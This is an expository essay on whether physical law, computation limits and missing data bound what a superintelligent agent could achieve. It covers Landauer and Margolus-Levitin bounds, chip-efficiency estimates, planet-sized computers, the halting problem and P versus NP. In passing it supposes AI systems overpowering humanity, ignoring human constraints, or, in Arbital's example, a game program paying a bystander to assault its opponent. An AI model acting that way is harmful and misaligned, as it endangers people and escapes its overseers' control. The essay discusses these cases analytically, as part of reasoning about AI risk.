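# Whether physical law or cognitive limits bound what a superintelligent agent can achieve

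## What is being asked, and the kinds of limit proposed

A superintelligence is an AI system that clearly outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly every intellectual task. People who worry about such a system and those who are skeptical disagree about how much it could do. It might think far better than any person and still have to wait for a cell culture to grow, or lack a measurement it needs to answer a question. How much such limits constrain it matters for AI risk, because an AI that tried to overpower humanity would have to carry out its plan in the physical world.

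Discussions of these limits often start from an imagined mind without any. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every object, and that is "sufficiently vast to submit this data to analysis". For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace was encouraged by successes in astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would shift the date. Laplace thought that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that its motion looks like chance only because of human ignorance.

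Laplace assumes that his intelligence already has the laws, the data and the ability to calculate. A real agent has to acquire all three and then use them to act, which Laplace's intelligence does not do.

Several kinds of limit might stop a real agent. Physical law caps the speed of signals, sets a minimum energy for much of computing and rules out some machines. Calculation takes time and hardware, and for some problems the work grows so fast with the problem's size that no computer could finish large cases. Observations may be missing, and thought alone does not replace a measurement that nobody took. Experiments take time, as when a trial has to follow patients for five years. Finally, an agent may fail to think of the right theory or plan, and data and computing power cannot help it evaluate an idea it never had.

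Laplace's intelligence also seems to stand outside the universe it predicts. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) showed that a predictor inside the universe faces an extra limit, because there is always at least one quantity it cannot predict. He describes a predictor by its set-up, which includes the question it is considering, and by its yes-or-no answer. It can predict a quantity if, for every value the quantity might take, some set-up makes it answer yes exactly when the quantity has that value. If the quantity is the opposite of the predictor's own answer, the predictor would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. The same kind of contradiction prevents anyone from assigning a truth value to "this sentence is false".

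Ten years later Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, stressed that the argument assumes nothing about the laws of physics. It would hold in a small, finite, orderly universe, and for computers more powerful than any that current theory allows. But it has little practical importance, and Wolpert himself says that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense". The fact it shows to be unpredictable depends on the predictor's own answer, and the theorem does not stop an agent from forecasting eclipses or bank failures as well as its data permit.

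### How capable a superintelligence would be

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adds a benchmark to the definition of superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because with better tools they could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. Their effort is roughly that of an entire specialised research field over a decade.

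Other writers assume different levels of ability. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, considers a thinker with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. Genewein and colleagues use a similar theoretical end point, AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that no computer can run.

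The implications of a limit depend on which agent it applies to. If Heninger and Johnson's thinker cannot do something, no weaker agent can do it either, but an agent more capable than Amodei's geniuses might still do a task that they cannot.

### Ceiling and headroom

The *ceiling* on a task is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small for two different reasons.

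A superintelligence might do no better than a person at a task because the task is easy. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. A task might also be so hard that nobody can do it well. Weather forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily, but Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess from local climate records. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small errors in estimating its present state grow exponentially. If no method can forecast far beyond ten days, a superintelligence asked for the weather on a particular day next year would do about as badly as a person.

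A performance ceiling applies to a particular task, though, and an agent in the real world can often change the task. Arbital's example is a noughts-and-crosses program that gets a message onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. Similarly, an agent that cannot forecast a storm a month ahead can still construct a building that will survive one. Showing that there is little room for improvement on one task therefore shows little about a goal that an agent could reach in several ways.

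### Two lists of limits

Genewein and colleagues insist that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they tabulate six fundamental limitations. In plain words they are these:

| Limitation | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals and of computation, the energy cost of erasing information, and the amount of information that fits in a region of space |
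| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough, for instance on organisms, economies or the weather |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter cannot exist with finite space and energy, and the rest take time and resources to build |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurement restrict both prediction and control |
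| Complexity theory | Some problems may take too many steps to solve even when an answer is easy to check (the P versus NP question), though good approximations are often cheap |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem put some questions beyond any general method |

They also warn that these limits "do not easily allow for making predictions" about concrete achievements, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. Neither the speed of light nor Gödel's theorem rules out a cure for ageing, for example. The likelier obstacles are missing data about cells and bodies, and trials that may need decades to show an effect. Nobody knows how much data would be enough or how much well-chosen experiments could shorten the wait, so we cannot tell from the table whether or when a cure is possible.

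Amodei's list overlaps with this one and adds human constraints, such as clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits. He expects a well-behaved AI to respect these constraints. An AI bent on harm might not, so this is the one limit on his list that gives little reassurance about catastrophe. He treats physical laws as absolute, but thinks many of the other limits weaken over time as an agent works around them. For example, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence would not fix that by itself, but it might speed up the building of a bigger accelerator.

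*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls fears of an all-powerful superintelligence exaggerated. It argues that today's AI grew out of knowledge that billions of people had built up through observation and trial, and that no independent AI system could gather fresh data on its own, however much computing power it had, because doing so requires bodies and instruments. Data do have to come from somewhere, but the conclusion also requires that an AI could not get hold of the instruments. The AI geniuses Amodei describes order materials, direct laboratory robots and tell human assistants which experiments to run. An AI that depends on people for its data is slower and easier to stop than one that does not, but it can still learn new things.

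An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) asks where such a loop would stop and lists six ceilings.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose a sufficiently unbalanced game and might face prediction problems that are simply intractable.
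- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- The best possible neural network may likewise fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data leave out a great deal, especially knowledge that people never put into words.
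- The climb may stall before any of these points, because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

An intelligence explosion could level off far below the first of these, and two explosions with different starting points could level off at different heights. Ord observes that writers on the subject sometimes assume, without saying so, that an explosion ends only at the first, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. But a proof about the optimal reasoner doesn't establish how capable an actual superintelligence would be, since a superintelligence might be well above every human expert and still far below the optimum.

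Ord distinguishes the limit on capability from the speed of progress towards it. Each cycle of improvement takes some minimum time, from seconds for adjusting the software around a model to decades for inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, progress may still be very fast, but it will not grow without bound within a finite period.

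How much room for progress remains below the physical limits is very uncertain, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate it in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measure it in "effective compute", which counts better software and better chips as if they were extra hardware. For software, they compare the roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations they attribute to a human's lifetime learning with the 10^29 they expected for training GPT-6. If the operations are equally useful, matching human efficiency would gain a factor of 10^5. Human brains are not optimal learners either, and improving on them might multiply that gain by between 10^4 and 10^12. The middle of the combined range is about 10^13. Better chips might contribute another factor of 10^6 and more chip factories 10^5, for a total gain of around 10^24 using only energy captured on Earth.

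The total comes from a self-described rough research note and should be treated as a rough estimate. Ord adds that it is unclear whether even unlimited effective compute would make a system excel at tasks where no one has a clean way to score the answers. A 10^24-fold increase in computing therefore does not imply an equal increase in ability. Still, the estimate makes it hard to argue that physics alone will halt AI near the human level.

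### Known laws and actual laws

Any limit derived from physics rests on the *known laws*, which are physics as people now understand it. These may differ from the *actual laws* of the universe, which are what bind a superintelligence.

The LessWrong forum's entry on *strong uncontainability* illustrates the gap with an air conditioner. Somebody from the 10th century, asked how the 20th century might cool a house, could suggest diverting a stream through the living room, but not an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a motor. The entry asks why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws. It also gives reasons to trust some known limits. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to say that no agent, however smart,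 will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. And if faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have turned up.

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, makes the strongest case that the known laws are good enough for most purposes. Modern physical theories called effective field theories specify the range of energies in which they apply, and physicists have tested the current one across all the energies that matter for biology, chemistry and technology. Carroll argues that new particles may well appear in colliders without changing how a cell or an engine works. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that leading minds in many ages would have claimed the same, from the ancient Greeks to the physicists after Newton. That is a fair warning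 about confidence, but Carroll's argument relies on the current theory specifying where it would break down, which Newton's theory did not do.

Even if Carroll is right, a superintelligence could still surprise everyone without finding a new physical law. The air conditioner uses no exotic physics, but people in the 10th century didn't understand how ordinary gases and metals behave. People today can write down the equations for atoms but know only a little about what atoms do when someone arranges them cleverly.

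### What each kind of evidence can establish

A derivation from physics can show that no agent will exceed some speed or efficiency, provided the known laws hold, but not how close any machine will get. A bound far above present machines also excludes very little. Theorems about computation don't depend on the known laws of physics in the same way, but they tend to concern worst cases or perfect methods. A typical example is the halting problem, where no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, another forum post, points out that a checker that may answer "I don't know" can still settle many cases, and that an AI improving its own code needs answers only about the code it is working on.

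Measurements of predictability, such as the track record of weather forecasts, show how well current methods work with current instruments. They are evidence of a limit on prediction only when a theory explains why better methods would not help.

Historical evidence has a similar weakness, because it shows what human scientists needed, and a better thinker may have needed less. Amodei's example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind it, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. That delay came from a missing idea, while particle physics today is short of data, so each episode has to be examined to see which was lacking.

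When an AI system succeeds at a test, it proves that the task is possible, but a failure shows only that one system could not do it at the time. Engineering cases can measure how far calculation has replaced physical testing in a particular field, but the answer for bridges may not apply to drugs. Fiction about superhuman minds proves nothing about what such minds could do, although a story sometimes states a claim precisely enough to be checked. Philosophical argument can establish that a mind might be unable to form certain ideas, but it is much harder to establish by argument alone whether any of those ideas would be useful.

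Contests between stronger and weaker players are the most directly relevant to catastrophe, because a player can win without playing perfectly. Chess programs beat human champions despite being some way from perfect. A superintelligence could likewise stop improving at the lowest of Ord's ceilings and still defeat humanity, if that ceiling is far enough above human ability in whatever decides the contest. Results from board games cannot show what would decide a real conflict, because the two sides would not start with equal pieces.

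## Limits derived from physics on speed, energy and memory

Brains and computers are physical objects, so physics limits how fast they can work, how much energy they need and how much they can store. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) pointed out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that we can calculate these limits from a few constants of nature, without knowing how engineers will build future computers.

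### Where the bounds come from

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that NVIDIA's H100, a chip for AI work, performs 1.83 billion steps per second. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one step, so the parts of a much larger machine cannot all respond to one another at every step.

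Erasing information takes energy, as Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. When a computer resets a bit to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1, two possible states of the memory become one. But the microscopic laws of motion never merge two states of a whole system into one, so some trace of the old value must survive. If it is nowhere in the computer's memory, it has gone into the random motion of the surrounding molecules. This raises their entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they might be in, by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At absolute temperature T, the computer must therefore give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3×10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature.

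The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) estimates that it is about a hundred times lower at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, than at room temperature. On Earth, however, a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved, because it has to pump heat into warmer surroundings.

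The Margolus-Levitin bound, from the 1990s, limits how fast a computer can operate. To perform a logical operation, a computer has to move into a physical state that a measurement could distinguish from the previous one. A quantum state changes because its components of different energy oscillate at different rates, and when there is little energy they take longer to get out of step. The change takes at least πħ/2E, where E is the average energy and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or 6×10^33 for every joule it contains. It must contain this energy but need not use it up. Lloyd adds that dividing the energy among many slow processors or a few fast ones leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged.

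Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He divided the energy equivalent of a computer's mass, mc², by Planck's constant, which gives about 1.4×10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted the reasoning, partly because Bremermann misread the uncertainty principle for energy and time. Sandberg quotes Landauer's complaint that anyone can write such a formula on a napkin over lunch, and that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins". Bremermann's figure is still not far from the Margolus-Levitin bound, which is exactly four times larger for the same mass.

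The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits in a region of space. If the region's size and energy are limited, its contents have a limited range of possible positions and momenta, and quantum uncertainty limits how many distinguishable states that range can contain. The number of bits is at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2), where E is the region's energy, R is its radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg expresses this as 2.6×10^43 multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. A proton could hold no more than 44 bits.

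### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these ideas to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9×10^16 joules and could perform about 5×10^50 operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory by calculating how many bits a litre of radiation with that much energy could register, and got about 2×10^31. The Bekenstein bound for the same litre is tens of billions of times higher, so it is too loose to be of much use here.

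The computer would run at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct its errors, which means erasing bits. Even at one error per ten billion operations, it would need to take in and give off 4×10^26 watts, about the sun's power output.

Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits. He describes a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each of about 10^25 atomic nuclei. Electromagnetic forces could flip each bit perhaps 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second, which is 10^30 times his figure for computers in 2000. Getting data in and out would be a problem, because reading just 10^23 bits through a single channel at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

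The Margolus-Levitin bound is closer to practice than the ultimate laptop is. According to Lloyd, small quantum computers were already flipping single bits as fast as the energy of the interaction allowed, but they were slow overall because almost all their energy was locked up in the mass of their atoms.

### What 20 watts can pay for

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At the Landauer limit, that power would allow about 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. Comparing this figure with brains and chips requires converting erasures into arithmetic operations. Davidson and colleagues allow about ten erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. Eight are needed because two numbers go in and only one comes out, and the rest are for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, 20 watts would allow about 7×10^20 arithmetic operations per second.

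The amount of computation the brain does with its 20 watts is much less certain. Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. He concluded that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed. These figures are for a computer that does the brain's tasks, perhaps in a quite different way.

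NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists 17.5×10^15 8-bit operations per second for its Rubin processor and a power of 1,800 watts in one configuration. This is about 2×10^14 operations per second for every 20 watts. The table also includes Ho and colleagues' estimate of the best that current types of chip could do, converted to 8-bit arithmetic.

| On 20 watts | Arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|
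| Landauer limit, at ten erasures per operation | 7×10^20 |
| Ceiling for present-style chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2×10^16 |
| Human brain (Carlsmith) | 10^15, with 10^13 to 10^17 plausible |
| Rubin processor (NVIDIA) | 2×10^14 |

By these figures, the Rubin processor is about 3.5 million times less efficient than the Landauer limit permits, and the brain is about 700,000 times less efficient than the limit. Carlsmith's range would put the factor for the brain between 7,000 and 70 million.

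Jacob Cannell disputes that the brain has so much room for improvement. In the forum post *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that the brain uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed to send signals along its wiring, given how the wiring is laid out. He also argues that a bit needs around 50 times the Landauer energy to be reliable, and that the brain's analogue multiplication uses far more energy than flipping a few switches.

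A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects to each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but physics does not require the computer to dissipate that energy when it erases the bit. Nor does physics require multiplication to be analogue, and a digital version could use thousands of times less energy. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

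Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so. That leaves little disagreement about the physics. Ho and colleagues' figures partly support him on the engineering, since their ceiling for ordinary chips is only about 20 times better than the central estimate for the brain.

But an AI isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. In response to this kind of point, Cannell notes that building more chips takes time and money. Poor efficiency can therefore slow an AI's growth, but this doesn't show that the AI must stay near human ability.

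### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer could in principle avoid most erasure. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes this as the only way around the limit. Avoiding erasure requires reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs.

The ordinary AND operation, which gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, is not reversible, because a result of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. Lloyd describes a reversible gate that takes in three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. No information is lost, and an engineer can build AND, NOT and copying out of this gate alone. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps are enough for any computation. A reversible machine draws energy from a store, such as a battery, and returns it after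 each operation. Sandberg reports that the extra time and memory required are modest.

Some erasure remains because correcting an error turns several possible faulty states into one correct state, which destroys information. An agent also keeps taking in observations it could not have predicted, and Sandberg notes that it may have no way to undo them. Once its memory is full, it has to erase something to make room. A machine that ignored the outside world could therefore come closer to computing without dissipating energy than one that was trying to act in it.

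Engineers have built reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones, according to Lloyd. Ho and colleagues leave reversible circuits out of their estimate because they would require substantially redesigning today's chips, and Cannell doubts that they will ever be practical at room temperature. So reversible computing evades the Landauer limit in principle, but nobody knows how much energy it would save in a large, fast machine.

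### A computer the size of a planet

If efficiency is limited, a superintelligence could still grow by adding hardware. Sandberg's paper examines how far this could go, using "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets or larger. One of his examples, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and nearly twice the Earth's mass. It could not be much bigger, because at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres gravity would start to crush the diamond at its centre.

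Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus, a delay a person would hardly notice. But Zeus's components switch once every picosecond, a trillionth of a second. By Sandberg's calculation, a component goes through about 40 billion steps while a message arrives from a distant part of the sphere. If each step felt as long as the basic cycle of a human neuron, about a thousandth of a second, the message would seem to take more than a year.

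A signal crosses a human brain in about one neural cycle. To match this, Zeus would have to be 0.3 millimetres across.

Wiring is also a problem. Sandberg assumes that each processor has 100 links and that only one link in a hundred is long-distance, but the cables still take up 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Zeus is therefore a layer of processors just over a kilometre thick around an interior full of cables.

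A mind can be larger if it thinks more slowly. The human mind takes a few hundred milliseconds to act as a whole, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind at normal speed could extend over about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. The maximum size is inversely proportional to the mind's speed, so it would be 3 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed and 30 metres at a million times.

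Sandberg suggests that a large mind could work around internal delays by dividing its work into levels, as the brain does. Small, fast parts would handle most tasks, and slower levels above them would step in when needed. He thinks the highest level might not notice its own slowness, just as people feel like single agents despite delays in their brains. But the fast parts would have to make many decisions before the rest could respond, so the bigger and faster the system, the more it would resemble an organisation rather than a single thinker.

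Spreading a computer out also helps it shed heat. Sandberg's first example, a computer called Zeus kept at 4 degrees above absolute zero, can radiate only about 10 gigawatts, enough to erase about 3×10^32 bits per second. His second example, a swarm of computers around the sun at the Earth's distance, could erase about 8×10^45 bits per second, but messages would take 11 minutes on average to travel between its parts.

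These limits would hardly handicap an AI on Earth. Light can travel halfway around the planet in less than a tenth of a second, so separate copies of the AI could coordinate far faster than human organisations do.

### How much headroom is left

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how much more efficient chips can become without a change in their basic design. Today's chips are digital, and lose almost all the energy stored in a transistor or wire each time it switches. The estimate adds up two costs:

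- Switching a transistor reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, and a single 4-bit operation may involve anything from 30 to 3,000 switches.
- Each switch also charges at least one wire, and the energy for that depends on the wire's length and the voltage.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. That is about 200 times better than the H100. In 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's newer Rubin processor performs about 2.2×10^12 operations per joule and the H100 about 1.4×10^12, so a factor of about 130 remains. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of such chips has been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about two decades.

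This factor of 200 is the first part of the millionfold gain that Davidson and colleagues estimate from better chips. The rest would need new kinds of hardware that approach the Landauer limit. They estimate a further factor of 10^5 from making more chips, assuming that AI's share of the world's electricity grows a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth multiplies the total energy supply by 3,000. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another factor of a billion.

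Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about tenfold per year. Better hardware for the same money contributes a factor of only 1.5, while higher spending contributes 2.5 and better algorithms 3. The Landauer limit doesn't directly restrict spending or algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, list ways in which machines could exceed the brain in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that machines could get near the physical limits on each. Their most concrete argument is about speed. Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times per second. If it took a thousand transistor operations in sequence to match a single neural spike, a machine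 could still think 10,000 times faster than a person.

This calculation concerns how quickly steps can follow one another and gives little indication of how many transistors would have to work in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors are needed to simulate the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

Energy doesn't seem to rule out such a speed. If 10^15 operations per second are enough for a human-level mind, running it 10,000 times faster would take 10^19, which Rubin processors could do on about a megawatt. Even if the mind needs 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, the same speedup would take about 100 megawatts, which a single data centre could draw. The software for such a mind would also have to exist, and moving data fast enough might be harder than supplying the power. Carlsmith warns that arithmetic is often not the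 bottleneck.

The claim that machines could get near the physical limits needs more support than the fact that physics permits it. Physics also permits Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, and he gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will build it. But an AI could be thousands of times faster than people and still be very far from any of the fundamental bounds.

### Could new physics loosen the bounds?

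Of these bounds, the Landauer limit is probably the least likely to turn out false if the known laws of physics need revising, because it rests on the second law of thermodynamics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that thermodynamics has survived scientific revolutions that overturned other theories, and that it applies in classical mechanics, relativity and quantum theory. However, reversible computing makes the Landauer limit one of the easiest bounds to avoid.

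The Margolus-Levitin bound follows from basic quantum mechanics, and laboratory devices have operated at it. To loosen it, physicists would have to find an error in quantum mechanics. The bound limits only the rate of operations, and a better method may need fewer of them. For example, quantum computers can factor large numbers in far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers.

Faster-than-light signals are a more open question. General relativity has solutions containing wormholes, which are shortcuts between distant places. Sandberg notes that a mind could use them to spread across the universe and still have short internal delays. Nobody knows whether usable wormholes can exist. Holding one open would take a large amount of negative energy, and a theorem appears to forbid wormholes under fairly general assumptions.

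The Bekenstein bound is the hardest to test. It matters most in extremely dense objects such as black holes, where gravity and quantum effects are strong, and physicists have no established theory that combines them. Lloyd's estimate of memory is less sensitive to unknown physics. If there were 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle as he assumed, the one-kilogram computer could store only ten times as much.

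Bounds can also change without new physics. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer and Bennett used laws he already knew to show that this was wrong. Finding another such loophole may be more likely than finding a new law, because computers operate at everyday energies, where Carroll argues that current theory is reliable. New physics could also make a bound stricter, but it could not rule out anything that brains and chips already do.

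For machines that people might build in the coming decades, the most important limit is the factor of about 200 that Ho and colleagues estimate. It comes from the properties of transistors and metal wires. Reversible circuits, optical connections or superconductors could each raise it under known physical law.

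## Limits proved about computation, and how they changed in 2026

Physics limits how many operations a computer can perform, so whether an agent can solve a problem depends on how many operations the problem needs. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer some questions, and that others can be answered only by slow algorithms. For most questions that seem to need slow algorithms, nobody has found a fast one, and experts conjecture, but have not proved, that none exists. In autumn 2026, AI systems disproved one of the most widely used of these conjectures and proved several others.

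### What no algorithm can decide

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Someone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text. D loops for ever if H reports that P stops, and stops if H reports that P runs for ever.

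Now suppose D runs on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered that D runs for ever, and if D runs for ever, H must have answered that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements about whole numbers neither proved nor disproved. Turing's proof that no computer can solve the halting problem implies a version of this theorem. If such axioms correctly settled whether each program stops, a computer could solve the halting problem by listing every possible proof until it reached the one it needed.

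Henry Rice extended Turing's argument in 1953 to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a zero. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. Engineers have proved, for example, that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The theorem therefore doesn't support Raye's inference, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, that a superintelligence would have to simulate another one, or even itself, to predict it. Today's neural networks are much harder to prove anything about, but that difficulty comes from how people build them.

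Raye also cites a theorem associated with Gregory Chaitin, that almost no string of bits has a description much shorter than itself. There are too few short descriptions for every string to have one, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Raye concludes that much of history, turbulence and ecology has no short description. But the theorem is about strings picked at random, and data about the world don't resemble those. A photograph, for example, usually compresses well because neighbouring points have similar colours.

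The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory must either stop or return to a state it has been in before, so in principle an observer could always find out which. However, even 1,000 bits of memory have 2^1000 possible states, far too many to go through, so the obstacle on real machines is usually the amount of computation required.

### Problems with a proven cost

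A variation on Turing's argument shows that some solvable problems take a very long time. One is to decide whether a program n characters long, when run on its own text, answers "no" within 2^n steps. A computer can do this by running the program for that long. Suppose a faster program, F, could always answer correctly in fewer than 2^n steps. If F answered "no" about itself, the correct answer would be "yes", and if it answered "yes", the correct answer would be "no", so F cannot exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general version in 1965, which implies that computers can always solve more problems if given enough extra time.

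The question about F is artificial, but some familiar problems are provably just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their theorem does not limit how well a computer can play on the usual 64 squares, where chess programs long ago surpassed every human.

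### P, NP and 3-SAT

Nobody has a proof of this kind for most problems of practical interest. The standard example is 3-SAT. It starts from a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each mentioning at most three variables. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

A computer can easily check a proposed assignment by going through the list, but finding one that works may be much harder. With 100 variables there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30, and a computer that tried 10^15 of them per second would need 40 million years. Faster methods exist. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n for n variables. At the same speed, it would take about nine days for 100 variables, but 2×10^19 years for 200.

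An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^2 or n^3. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of those where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with 3-SAT. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that whenever solutions can be checked in polynomial time, they can also be found in polynomial time.

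Every other problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT. A computer checking a solution works in steps, each of which changes a few bits of its memory according to fixed rules. A programmer can introduce a variable for each bit at each step and write the rules as clauses. An assignment that satisfies all the clauses describes a successful check and includes the solution. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Problems with this property are *NP-hard*. They include finding the shortest route through a set of cities and many kinds of scheduling.

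P versus NP is still open. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, and that even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time, but possibly far less than 2^n. An algorithm from 1985 solves it in about 2^(0.69n) steps, and by 1999 researchers had lowered the 0.69. That year Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, there is some ε above 0 for which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(εn), so researchers could not bring the 0.69 arbitrarily close to zero.

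In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. For every ε above 0, however small, there is an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its paper the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of its model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (short chunks of text) with no human input. The proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

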